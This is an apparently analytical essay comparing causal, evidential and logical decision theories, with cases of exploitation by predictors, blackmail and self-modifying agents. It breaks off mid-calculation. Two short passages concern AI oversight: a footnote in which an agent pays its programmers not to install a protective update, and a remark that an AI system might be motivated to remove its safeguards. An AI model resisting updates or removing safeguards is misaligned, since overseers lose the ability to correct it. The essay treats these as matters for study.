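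A Dutch book is a scheme that guarantees a loss. Some people would object that this scheme isn't a genuine Dutch book, because the seller knows more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that someone else could make the forecast and fill the boxes. If the seller never looks inside, she knows no more about the contents than the buyer.

CDT's advice also changes in Newcomb's problem, but there it changes because the predictor has taken its snapshot. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the forecast was made before Monday. The buyer's valuation changes only because Tuesday's choice, which was in the future on Monday, is now his present choice.

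Schwarz defends this kind of change in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* with a game called Newcomb Insurance. The agent first plays Newcomb's problem with an empty clear box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. It must then bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. An agent that follows Schwarz's version of CDT takes only the opaque box, bets that the forecast was right and expects $125. It knows that, with the same money in the boxes, it could have had $175 by taking both and betting the other way.

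Schwarz does not count this as a mistake. At each stage the agent controls only its present choice, and it should treat its later choices like another person's. If it took both boxes now, it would still bet later that the forecast was right, and would end up worse off.

This is a good defence of what the buyer does on Monday in the Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that other theories would also advise paying the $0.20 if the buyer expects to follow CDT on Tuesday. But the fee is worth paying only because he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and the defence doesn't justify that purchase. Choosing a whole plan in advance would save him the fee, but would not help if the seller made only Tuesday's offer.

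Gallow gives a case that causes more trouble for Schwarz's version of CDT. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box in the cycle (A to B, B to C, C to A). A predictor has forecast both choices and put nothing in the box it expected the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box in the cycle, and a $100 debt in the remaining one.

Suppose the agent has taken A. If it is going to keep A, then A is probably empty and B probably holds $100, so swapping would gain it $40. If it is going to swap, then A probably contains the debt and B is probably empty, so swapping is still $40 better. Swapping is therefore ratifiable, and a CDT agent pays the $60 to swap. If the predictor is never wrong, the CDT agent ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even.

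Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts the debt in the first box of agents who swap and nothing in the first box of agents who don't. He still finds it odd that an agent would pay to swap a box it had chosen from three that looked exactly alike. The case is a less clear example of exploitation than the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer can be certain of losing nothing by refusing everything.

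### Evidential Blackmail

EDT agents turn down the Adversarial Offer, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to take money from them. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. It has heard rumours about the chief executive of a company it invests in, and it thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher, known for honesty, has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay a demand. The researcher also finds out whether there is a scandal, and then asks the agent for $100 million in just two situations:

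- There is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that the agent will refuse.

The agent learns this rule from the message, but not which situation it is in. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is the better news, so it pays.

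But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. It only affects how often the researcher has a reason to write:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

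Both agents suffer the scandal equally often, but the one that pays also loses $100 million in the other 99.6% of cases. A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying can't affect whether the scandal has happened, and an LDT agent refuses because the scandal does not depend on the output of its decision procedure.

Among agents who get the message, those who pay lose less, as a defender of EDT can point out. But this compares many payers who were never in danger with a few refusers who were. An EDT agent prefers to pay once it reads the message, but before any message arrives it would prefer to be committed to refusing, because that commitment would be evidence of an average loss of $0.6 million instead of $100.2 million.

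The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT agents who know themselves well enough will usually not make choices just to get good news. Soares and Fallenstein say this defence does not apply to Evidential Blackmail. Other attempts to repair EDT let the agent reconsider after learning what it was about to choose, but Soares and Fallenstein judge these largely unsuccessful so far.

They assume a perfect predictor for simplicity, and the sum demanded depends heavily on this. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability *a*, whichever way the agent would answer and whether or not there is a scandal. For an agent that gets the message and refuses, the probability of a scandal is:

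0.004*a* / (0.004*a* + 0.996(1 − *a*))

EDT recommends paying $100 million only if this is above about two-thirds, which requires an accuracy of about 99.8%. If the researcher is right only 90% of the time, the probability of a scandal is about 3.5% for an agent that refuses and almost zero for one that pays, so the agent would pay up to about $5 million. An EDT agent would pay some amount to any predictor with an accuracy above 50%, but much less to a weak predictor than to a strong one.

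### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a threat that works against CDT agents. The researcher again has the source code of a rich artificial agent and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates taking risks and releases the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay.

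When a CDT agent learns that the virus has been released, it pays $100 million to avoid losing at least $150 million. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw that the agent would pay. An agent that would have refused never faces the threat and loses nothing. An EDT agent also pays, because once it has seen the virus, refusing is evidence of a larger loss.

The agent is in a worse position than the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, who could decline the boxes when he saw them. Once the threat arrives, the agent has no option without a substantial loss. Only a disposition to refuse would have protected it, so the case counts as exploitation only if that disposition was available to it.

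Such a disposition loses an agent money only when a threat comes anyway. Suppose a less accurate researcher threatens every agent that would pay and, by mistake, one in ten of those that would refuse. Those who pay lose $100 million each. If the virus costs exactly $150 million, those who refuse lose $15 million on average. The researcher has reason to avoid such mistakes, because an unpaid threat costs the researcher $150 million too. Even someone indifferent to risk would need to be more than 60% sure of payment before releasing the virus, since at 60% the expected gain and the expected loss are both $60 million.

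Randomising is also less useful as a defence here than in the Adversarial Offer. Once a CDT agent has received the threat, it strictly prefers paying, so it has no reason to randomise. A policy of refusing to pay makes sense if the agent chooses it before the threat, but even that can be too late. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the researcher works from source code copied before the agent had a chance to change, so adopting the policy afterwards can't causally affect the prediction.

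### Can an agent learn that it is predictable?

A simple repeated game called "predictors exist" suggests that a CDT agent would not draw the right conclusion even from repeated losses to the same predictor. In each round the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If the predictor forecast the player's word correctly, the player loses 1 unit and the game continues. If the forecast was wrong, the player gains 3 units and the game ends.

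A good predictor will win round after round, and an EDT agent that notices this will soon stop playing. A CDT agent makes the same calculation as the buyer of the boxes. Whatever probabilities it gives to the two possible forecasts, at least one of the two words has a chance of 1/2 or more of proving the predictor wrong. Saying that word seems to be worth at least 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1 unit, so the agent plays again. Even if it accepts that the predictor has beaten it a hundred times and can predict everybody else, it will keep playing as long as it treats the next forecast as independent of its next choice.

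A defender of CDT can reply that the agent loses money because it is wrong about what causes what, and that a sensible agent would revise its beliefs after so many losses. *ACDT* describes an agent that can revise them. A standard CDT agent represents its situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and removes every arrow that leads into its own choice. The modified agent also removes these arrows, but then considers adding new ones from its choice to other parts of the diagram, including the predictor's earlier forecast. It keeps whichever diagram best predicts what it experiences, then chooses as CDT would.

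After a few rounds of "predictors exist", a diagram with an arrow from the agent's choice to the forecast fits the results better than one without it, so the agent leaves the game. The agent doesn't need to know whether the arrow stands for a predictor or for something stranger, such as influence on the past. It will also one-box in Newcomb's problem if it has tried both options several times.

Adding arrows freely to its causal graph could lead an ACDT agent into the same mistake as an EDT agent. *ACDT* discusses a close variant of Evidential Blackmail in which the rumour is about termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage, and the letter asks for $1,000. The agent has to consider that its choice might influence whether it has termites, as well as whether it gets the letter. If it meets enough of these cases, it learns that only the arrow to the letter improves its predictions, and it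 refuses to pay, whereas a standard CDT agent refuses from the start.

Another approach tests advice by its results, without deciding what causes what. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies this to a simplified Adversarial Offer. A program chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the program, run on this same problem, takes the sure payment, and 0 otherwise. The second option therefore pays nothing whenever the program chooses it.

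Their learner faces this choice repeatedly and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward for taking it. The learner must keep testing hypotheses that predict more than it expects to get, and it can keep rejecting them only if the rewards fall short of the predictions. It must also not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. The hypothesis "take the sure payment and get 1/2" is always correct, so the learner can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, it must expect at least 1/2, and because it can't keep overestimating, it must also earn that much on average. It can do this only by taking the sure payment in almost every round.

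The learner does not need to randomise to do this. Under many standard theories of learning, an agent should minimise regret, the gap between what it earned and what its other options would have earned. In games like this one, that is impossible without randomising. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that a rational agent must minimise regret, partly because keeping regret low can mean earning less.

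Other learners may never settle on the safe option. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a result by Bell and colleagues about programs that learn the value of each action by trial and error. When rewards depend on the program's policy, as they do with a predictor, such programs can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable, even if it is the best one. Declining in the Adversarial Offer isn't ratifiable. If a program nearly always declined, the seller would fill both boxes. An occasional experimental purchase that she hadn't foreseen would then make money, and the program would start buying again. This can't happen in the simplified game, because the predictor foresees the experiments too.

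Learning also takes time, and the agent loses money on its mistakes until it has learned. Oesterheld and colleagues guarantee good results only in the long run, with no limit on how much the learner loses first. In the Adversarial Offer each mistake costs $0.25 on average, but a blackmailer may ask for $100 million the first time. An agent could avoid that loss by learning from what happened to others, but the agent in *ACDT* must first learn that the fate of similar agents is evidence about its own.

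## Can an agent protect itself by changing its decision procedure?

An agent that can't bear the losses it would need to learn from might protect itself by changing how it decides before anybody predicts it. CDT itself recommends this in Newcomb's problem, and it would also do so in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer could bind himself before the seller studied him, his commitment would help cause her forecast, so CDT would recommend that he commit to declining both boxes.

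The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if someone is about to steal a CDT agent's source code, CDT recommends paying for the chance to commit to refusing any threat.

*The Newcomb problem* (Burgess 2004) divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gained its information. Burgess holds that the agent should commit to one-boxing in the first stage and that two-boxing is rational in the second.

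### Two chances to change

Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that gets a chance to change itself in each stage. A CDT agent knows that it will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and events happen in this order:

- At *t* = 1, the agent can rewrite its own code.
- At *t* = 2, someone copies the agent.
- At *t* = 3, the original and the copy can each rewrite their own code.
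- At *t* = 4, they play the game.

The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose neither program has changed by *t* = 4, and let *p* be the agent's probability that the copy will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so the agent defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1.

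At *t* = 1 there is only one program, so any change the agent makes to its code will also be in the copy. If it makes itself cooperate, both programs will cooperate and each will get 2. If it changes nothing, each will get 1. CDT therefore recommends the change, and the agent would give up anything less than 1 unit to make it. This assumes that the two programs can't tell which of them is the original. If they could, a selfish agent would do even better with code that made only the copy cooperate.

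Now suppose the agent missed its first chance to rewrite itself and has reached *t* = 3. The copy already exists, and rewriting one program does not change the other. Let *p* now be the probability that the copy will cooperate after any rewriting of its own. If the agent makes itself cooperate, it expects 2*p*. If it remains a CDT agent and defects, it expects 2*p* + 1, so it does not rewrite itself. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

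According to Soares and Fallenstein, this calculation neglects the logical fact that if one program rewrites itself, the other will too, because the two are identical. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* sets out a form of LDT that recommends mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of an agent that followed it would cooperate at *t* = 4 without rewriting themselves.

The CDT agent has the same preferences at *t* = 3 as it did at *t* = 1. CDT's recommendation changes because CDT holds fixed whatever the present choice can't affect, and by *t* = 3 that includes the copy. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's optimization target changes even if its preferences don't, and at *t* = 1 CDT recommends preventing that change.

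Rewriting its code can protect an agent better than an outside restraint. In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent expects to face Newcomb's predictor and pays $100 to hire an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it takes only the opaque box. Later, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100, and it accepts because it can then also take the $1,000 in the clear box. If the predictor foresaw this, the opaque box is empty and the agent ends up with $800, which is $200 less than if it had never hired anyone. An agent that had rewritten its code would turn down the second deal, because it would no longer be using CDT.

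### What does a CDT agent turn itself into?

A commenter on *Can you control the past* imagines two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob. They agree that two-boxing is right if Newcomb's problem takes them by surprise, but that they should commit to one-boxing in advance if they can. Alice suggests committing now. Bob doesn't object, but doubts it will help much, since they are unlikely ever to face this exact problem.

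A general rule would cover many more problems. Soares and Fallenstein work out which rule a CDT agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself at time *t*. From then on, the agent would do what would have looked best by CDT's standards at time *t*. Logical decision theorists call this decision procedure Son-of-CDT.

Arbital explains the rule with a clock. Suppose a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m., and a predictor makes a forecast about it at 9 a.m. The agent's decision at 7 a.m. affects the forecast if the predictor scans its brain at 8 a.m., but not if the scan took place at 6 a.m. The agent therefore gives itself these instructions:

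| | Before 7 a.m. | After 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| If a predictor scanned the agent | Take both boxes | Take only the opaque box |
| If someone cloned the agent | Defect against the clone | Cooperate with the clone |

Arbital summarises Son-of-CDT as using LDT for correlations formed after 7 a.m. and CDT for those formed earlier, although strictly, the cut-off may depend on causation rather than clock time.

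The predictor may know as much in one column as in the other, since a full simulation from a 6 a.m. scan would include the rewriting. Similarly, a clone made at 6 a.m. will rewrite itself into the same program as the original. The two will then be as alike as if the cloning had happened at 8 a.m., but they will defect against each other.

### Why not build a full LDT agent?

One critic of this account argued that a CDT agent would have no reason to stop at a hybrid. A CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can keep control, hand it to the hybrid, or hand it to a full LDT agent with the same goal. The LDT successor would take one box even if the predictor took its snapshot before the handover, so it would win money that the hybrid would miss and could make more paperclips. CDT recommends whatever causes the most paperclips, so the critic concluded that the agent would build the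 LDT successor.

However, a CDT agent wouldn't count the extra money as an effect of building that successor. If the snapshot dates from before the handover, the choice of successor can't causally change whether the million goes into the opaque box. By CDT's standards, the hybrid therefore earns $1,000 more, just as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. The same is true if the agent rewrites its own code instead of building a separate successor, since CDT gives no special weight to what happens inside the agent.

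The critic later conceded the point. They had assumed that creating a new agent would force the predictor to update its forecast and put the million in the box. Some predictors might do this, but the argument works only if all of them do. Even if the predictor did update, the CDT agent would have no reason to prefer the LDT successor to the hybrid. The new forecast would use information from after the handover, so the hybrid would also take only the opaque box.

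The critic was right that an agent bound to build an LDT successor would end up richer, provided the predictor could foresee this from the old snapshot. But a CDT agent that knows this still won't build one, for the same reason that it won't take only one box.

Son-of-CDT also might not always be this hybrid. A CDT agent chooses its successor by the results it expects, and these depend on whom the successor will meet. If the agent expected someone to give large rewards to programs that choose alphabetically, it might build one of those. If it expected its successor to meet a powerful agent hostile to some type of program, it would avoid building that type. So there may be no simple formula for Son-of-CDT in general. The 7 a.m. description is most plausible when others respond only to the agent's choices, or to forecasts of them, and not to how it makes them.

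### Does it matter that CDT recommends its own replacement?

Some people think CDT is good enough because a CDT agent would replace itself with something better. If the agent can build any successor it likes, its own faults will matter only until it hands over control. On this view, programmers who trust an artificial agent's goals could start with CDT and let the agent build whichever successor causes the best results. They would gain little by working out a better decision theory first.

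Soares and Fallenstein reject the idea of leaving the problem to the system itself. The successor that a CDT agent chooses is best only by CDT's standards. It will keep doing badly against anyone who has a snapshot of the agent from before the change, and it won't correct this because its own standards don't count it as a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer has the agent's original source code.

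A CDT agent that rewrites itself at once loses nothing if nobody has an old snapshot of it. If a rival has one, the agent may keep losing to that rival however often it rewrites itself, depending on what the rival can do with the snapshot.

Another defence of CDT is that agents suffer these losses because they missed an opportunity to commit. This explains why the program in the copying example does badly if it had no chance to change at *t* = 1. But the program could still make itself cooperate at *t* = 3, and CDT recommends against it. A defender of CDT therefore has to say that the program is right to refuse at *t* = 3 and was only unlucky not to have had the chance earlier.

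### Should a decision theory recommend itself?

The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham call a theory self-recommending if an agent that follows it would choose to keep following it. CDT fails this test whenever an agent expects to meet a predictor that has not yet studied that agent.

Arbital treats the failure as a sign of irrationality. Behavioural economists think something has gone wrong when a person pays $1 to throw a switch and then another $1 to throw it back. The agent that hires an assistant and then pays to get rid of him does much the same. New information can justify a change of mind, but an agent with constant goals should not be able to predict that it will reverse its preferences.

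Arbital also objects that CDT leaves us with two subjects to study where one would do: rational choice, and the complicated procedure that a rational agent would force its later self to follow. Arbital compares this to a theory of evidence that works normally except on matters concerning Fred from accounting, where people should believe everything Fred says. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exception for Fred is arbitrary. A causal decision theorist treats 7 a.m. as special because a change made then can influence later scans but not earlier ones.

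Many philosophers would also distinguish a standard for judging choices from a procedure for making them. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that does the most good, yet advise people not to calculate this for every choice, because calculating is slow and can make others distrust them. CDT could likewise be the correct account of which choices are rational, even if it implied that agents should use a different procedure to make them.

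Critics answer that Son-of-CDT makes some choices CDT would reject, so it isn't just a shortcut to the choices CDT approves of. When the scan comes after 7 a.m., Son-of-CDT deliberately leaves $1,000 behind, which CDT would reject at the moment of choice. Much of CDT's appeal is that it never tells an agent to do something certain to make things worse, given what is already settled. An agent that becomes Son-of-CDT gives up this advantage and still loses to predictors with old snapshots. The critics ask why it shouldn't adopt LDT outright.

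A defender can reply that wanting to be a different sort of agent doesn't show that one's present choices are wrong. Suppose a villain will destroy the world if he finds out you are a good person. You would have reason to become a bad person, but this doesn't show anything wrong with being good. The reply is less convincing for Newcomb's problem, because Newcomb's predictor, unlike the villain, cares only about what the agent will choose and not about the agent's character. A causal theorist who thinks Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality will see less of a difference between the cases.

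*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the difficult cases in this dispute are really about something like cooperating with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. Someone could then keep CDT as a theory of choice and still think that an agent should honour its commitments. But a program that reaches *t* = 3 without having rewritten itself hasn't made a commitment. To cooperate with its past self, it would have to honour a commitment that its past self would have made, which is close to being updateless.

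A decision theory can recommend itself without being good. Arbital's example is Alphabetical Decision Theory, which picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. An agent using it to choose between Alphabetical, Causal and Logical Decision Theory would therefore choose Alphabetical Decision Theory.

We can't require a decision theory to recommend itself in every situation. If someone offered a large enough reward to agents that chose alphabetically, followers of CDT, EDT and LDT would all have reason to switch. The more specific complaint against CDT is that it recommends its own replacement even when predictors care only about what the agent will choose.

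In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies this kind of stability mathematically. A property of an agent "tiles" if it persists as the agent modifies itself. Demski sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. This matters in practice because an AI system might start with safeguards and then have a motive to remove them.

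### Do EDT agents also want to change themselves?

Soares and Fallenstein briefly note that EDT has a similar instability, but the copying example doesn't show it. At *t* = 3, an EDT agent that knows the copy is identical treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. It therefore values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, so it cooperates without needing to rewrite itself. It also takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem when the scan happened at 6 a.m.

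An EDT agent does badly when it learns something that breaks the link between its choice and the outcome it cares about. Arbital describes a problem called Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which an agent that values its life at $1,000,000 is stranded in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers the agent a lift into town in exchange for an unenforceable promise to pay $1,000 on arrival.

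Once the EDT agent reaches town, it knows that it has survived. Refusing to pay would then be evidence only that the driver misjudged it, so it keeps the $1,000. A driver who foresees this will leave the agent in the desert. So while it is still there, the agent wants to bind itself to pay, because being bound would be evidence that it will be rescued. If the driver is never wrong, this commitment is worth $999,000 to the agent.

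The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the money, will take that box alone. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, since nothing it does now could be evidence that the million is missing. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that an EDT agent could avoid this by committing itself before it saw what was in the boxes, but it would need to understand the whole situation and have the chance to commit by then.

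A CDT agent therefore has to change its decision procedure before the predictor takes its snapshot. An EDT agent can change later, even after the predictor has filled the boxes, as long as the agent hasn't looked inside and the predictor could have foreseen the change. Likewise, in Evidential Blackmail, an EDT agent has to commit to refusing before it reads the message.

An early change may not fix everything wrong with EDT. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* considers an EDT agent that chooses a policy for its whole life as soon as it exists, before it can learn anything inconvenient. The paper describes a variant of the smoking lesion problem that this agent still gets wrong, although CDT solves it correctly.

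## Which part of an agent's past leaves it open to exploitation?

A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. can still lose to a predictor that scanned it at 6 a.m. In Newcomb's problem, the agent only misses a prize. But someone with an old copy of the agent's code can also take money from it, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a case called Retro Blackmail.

### Retro Blackmail

As in Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. This time, the researcher has the agent's original source code.

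The agent can also rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Both know this, and the researcher accounts for it in the forecast.

The agent would do best to rewrite itself so that it refuses to pay. The researcher could then predict this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent doesn't make the change, and it pays $100 million when the virus arrives. Any successor it would choose to become also pays.

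To make the forecast, the researcher reasons about an "instance" of the agent, which starts from the original code and gets the same chance to rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein set out two ways for the agent to think about this instance:

| | The CDT agent's argument | The argument for committing |
|---|---|---|
| How the two choices are related | Neither causes the other, so they are independent | The same program is considering the same question, so they match |
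| If the agent commits to refusing | The virus still comes if the instance didn't commit, and it costs $150 million | The instance commits too, so the virus never comes |
| If the agent doesn't commit | The virus is just as likely to come, but the agent can limit its loss to $100 million by paying | The instance doesn't commit either, so the virus comes and the agent pays $100 million |
| Conclusion | Don't commit | Commit |

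CDT and LDT disagree about the first row, and the rest follows from it. They disagree in the same way about the two copies that can each rewrite themselves before a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether Retro Blackmail counts as exploitation depends on the same disagreement. The agent has a chance to protect itself by making a commitment before any threat arrives, but declines. On the LDT view, it could therefore have avoided the loss. A causal decision theorist denies this, because committing would not have changed the researcher's forecast.

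The researcher can fairly simulate the agent's younger self, because the agent is still free to change later and a perfect predictor would foresee the change. The researcher also cares only about whether the agent will pay, not how it decides.

Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT agent would turn down the change even if it had the chance before the researcher got hold of the code. This is consistent with their earlier point that CDT recommends committing when someone is about to steal an agent's code, because that thief would take the current code, with the commitment in it. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher takes the original code, perhaps from an old backup. A commitment made today doesn't alter the backup, even if nobody steals it until next year.

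### Why would an agent pay $49 million to stay vulnerable?

In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent expecting Retro Blackmail might pay $49 million to prevent the protective change. For example, it might pay its programmers not to install an update that would make it refuse the blackmail.

The figure follows from the sums in the story. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the instance won't commit, in which case the researcher releases the virus. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are:

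| | Instance commits | Instance doesn't commit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 0 | 150 | 150*p* |
| Agent doesn't commit | 0 | 100 | 100*p* |

By this calculation, committing costs the agent an extra 50*p* million dollars. If *p* is 1, the agent should be willing to pay anything less than $50 million to avoid it. Paying $49 million to stop the change and then $100 million to the blackmailer totals $149 million, less than the $150 million it expects to lose if it commits. If *p* is 1/2, it would pay up to $25 million.

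Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent can consistently believe that *p* is 1. An agent with this belief won't commit, and neither will the instance, which reasons the same way, so the belief turns out to be true. The agent could also be certain that the instance will commit. It would then expect no virus and be indifferent about committing, but if it had even the slightest doubt, it would prefer not to. Under CDT, committing is not the better choice at any value of *p*.

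An agent that plans ahead can still be exploited through its past. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that chooses the best policy for responding to everything it might observe, and then sticks to it. This agent refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it judges policies by what they cause, and a policy it adopts now can't change a forecast made from its old code.

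They think the agent must also reason as LDT does, but admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to formalise this. The argument for committing is easy to follow in this case, but there is no agreed method for applying it to others.

### When does the exploitable period end?

This report uses "exploitable period" as a working term for the part of an agent's history from which a snapshot still lets a predictor profit from the agent later. The period depends on when the snapshot was taken, so the agent's loss may come years after the period ends.

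The period never ends for an agent that always follows CDT. If the agent turns itself into Son-of-CDT at 7 a.m., the period ends, but there are several ways to define when.

The agent can still be exploited using a forecast made after the 7 a.m. change, if the forecast is based on an older copy of its code. Suppose the researcher copies the code at 6 a.m., waits a year, and only then makes a forecast and sends the threat. All the researcher's reasoning comes after the change, but nothing the agent did at 7 a.m. affected it, so the agent pays.

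We could instead go by when the snapshot was taken, and say that the agent is vulnerable to anyone whose snapshot is from before 7 a.m. This gives the right answer for the code in the drawer, but the wrong one if the predictor updates its forecast. Suppose the researcher copies the code at 6 a.m., checks on the agent at 8 a.m. and sees that it has made itself refuse. The change affects the forecast even though the snapshot is old. A CDT agent that expected this check would have a reason to commit at 7 a.m.

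Third, the cut-off may depend on causation. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes an agent that acts as if it controls only what is both correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. On this account, the agent is protected exactly when its change of decision procedure can affect the forecast, regardless of which came first.

The causal account differs from the other two when an event is too far away for a signal to reach it in time. Imagine that an exact duplicate of the agent lives ten light years away and also rewrites itself at 7 a.m. At 8 a.m. a predictor there examines the duplicate, fills an opaque box or leaves it empty, and sends it to the agent for a game of Newcomb's problem. The predictor examined the duplicate an hour after the agent rewrote itself, but a signal from the agent's change would take ten years to arrive. The agent therefore takes both boxes, and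 if the predictor foresaw this, the opaque box is empty. Observers moving at different speeds can even disagree about whether the agent's change or the predictor's examination came first.

The three accounts give these answers:

| | Date of the change | Date of the snapshot | Causal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code copied at 6 a.m. and consulted a year later | Protected | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
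| Code copied at 6 a.m., forecast updated at 8 a.m. | Protected | Vulnerable | Protected |
| Distant duplicate examined at 8 a.m. | Protected | Protected | Vulnerable |

The causal account is right for Son-of-CDT, because a CDT agent chooses its successor based on what the choice will cause. The date of the snapshot is still a good guide in ordinary cases, where the predictor is nearby and doesn't update its forecast.

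On the causal account, an agent can treat two predictors differently even when they know the same things about it. Suppose both predictors scan the agent at 6 a.m. The first then watches the agent rewrite itself and bases her forecast on what she sees. The second doesn't watch, but correctly works out from the scan everything the first one sees. The agent takes one box against the first predictor and both boxes against the second. Critics of CDT find this absurd, but a causal decision theorist can reply that the agent's change affected only the first forecast.

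In practice, the agent may not know how a predictor got its information. Suppose it must give itself a single instruction at 7 a.m. to cover both possibilities. Let *u* be the probability that the predictor will check on the agent after the change, and assume that a predictor who checks makes no mistakes. In Newcomb's problem, an instruction to take one box gains the agent $999,000 if the predictor checks and costs it $1,000 if not. CDT therefore recommends this instruction whenever *u* is above 0.1%.

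In the blackmail case, the probability that the researcher checks, *u*, must be much higher. Suppose the agent is sure that a researcher who relies only on the old code will threaten it. If the agent has told itself to pay, it loses $100 million whether or not the researcher checks. If it has told itself to refuse, it loses nothing if the researcher checks and $150 million otherwise, so its expected loss is (1 − *u*) × $150 million. Refusing is better only if *u* is above one-third.

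### When does it begin?

A CDT agent is vulnerable from the moment it exists. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even then, what the researcher infers from the original code is causally independent of anything the agent does. Even if the agent's first act is to rewrite itself, its original code predates the change. Changing early shortens the exploitable period, so fewer snapshots can fall within it, but can't eliminate it.

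Changing again later doesn't help either. According to Arbital, any further agents that Son-of-CDT creates keep the same cut-off. Even several generations later, they treat forecasts differently depending on whether those forecasts are causally downstream of the original CDT agent's decision to write a successor. A predictor with the original code can therefore exploit later generations as easily as it could exploit Son-of-CDT, although snapshots of those generations are harmless by CDT's standards.

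The period that leaves an agent open to exploitation could begin before the agent exists. A predictor might have the programmers' plans, or know that a company always builds CDT agents. The agent can't affect this information any more than it can affect a copy of its original code. CDT therefore sets no earliest date for the period, and the only limit is how well the predictor can forecast from such early information. This also matters for arguments about deals supposedly made before an agent exists.

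Critics have asked how far into an agent's past a predictor could look for a decision procedure to exploit. Suppose a CDT agent has to propose how to split $10 with a rival, and neither gets anything if the rival rejects the proposal. A rival that can predict the agent might adopt a rule of rejecting any offer below $9.99. The agent then offers $9.99, because keeping one cent is better than nothing. Some logical decision theorists argue that the agent's successors would make the same offer, since the rival chose its rule in response to the original agent and the successors can't affect it.

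One critic objected that it is unclear who counts as a successor, and asked whether the rival would also keep $9.99 from an LDT agent whose programmer had an ancestor who followed CDT. The causal account suggests that ancestry doesn't matter by itself. The rival must be able to predict the later agent from what it knows about the ancestor, and the later agent must give in to rules adopted on that basis. Knowing someone's view of Newcomb's problem is very little help in predicting a program that their great-grandchild will write.

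### How likely is an old snapshot to cause a loss?

A practical objection is that few predictors will have a good early snapshot of the agent. The original code may be secret or lost. Even a predictor that has the code may not know what the agent has since observed, and so may be unable to predict what it will do now.

The strength of this objection depends on what the predictor needs to know. To profit from the Adversarial Offer, the seller has to predict which of two boxes the agent will buy, and that might depend on some small detail of the agent's recent experience. A blackmailer only has to predict whether the agent will pay. If CDT agents and the successors they choose all pay when the forecast comes from old information, the blackmailer may be able to predict this without running the code, just by knowing that the agent started out following CDT and has controlled its own changes since.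 An old snapshot of the agent may therefore stay useful to a blackmailer for much longer than to a seller.

An agent can also reduce the risk by deleting old copies of its code before anyone steals them. CDT can recommend this because deleting a copy prevents a would-be blackmailer from getting it. The agent might also hide that it ever followed CDT. Neither precaution helps once a blackmailer has the code.

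A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that:

- there is a 2% chance that a blackmailer obtains a usable early snapshot
- a blackmailer who has one and expects the agent to pay goes ahead with the threat half the time
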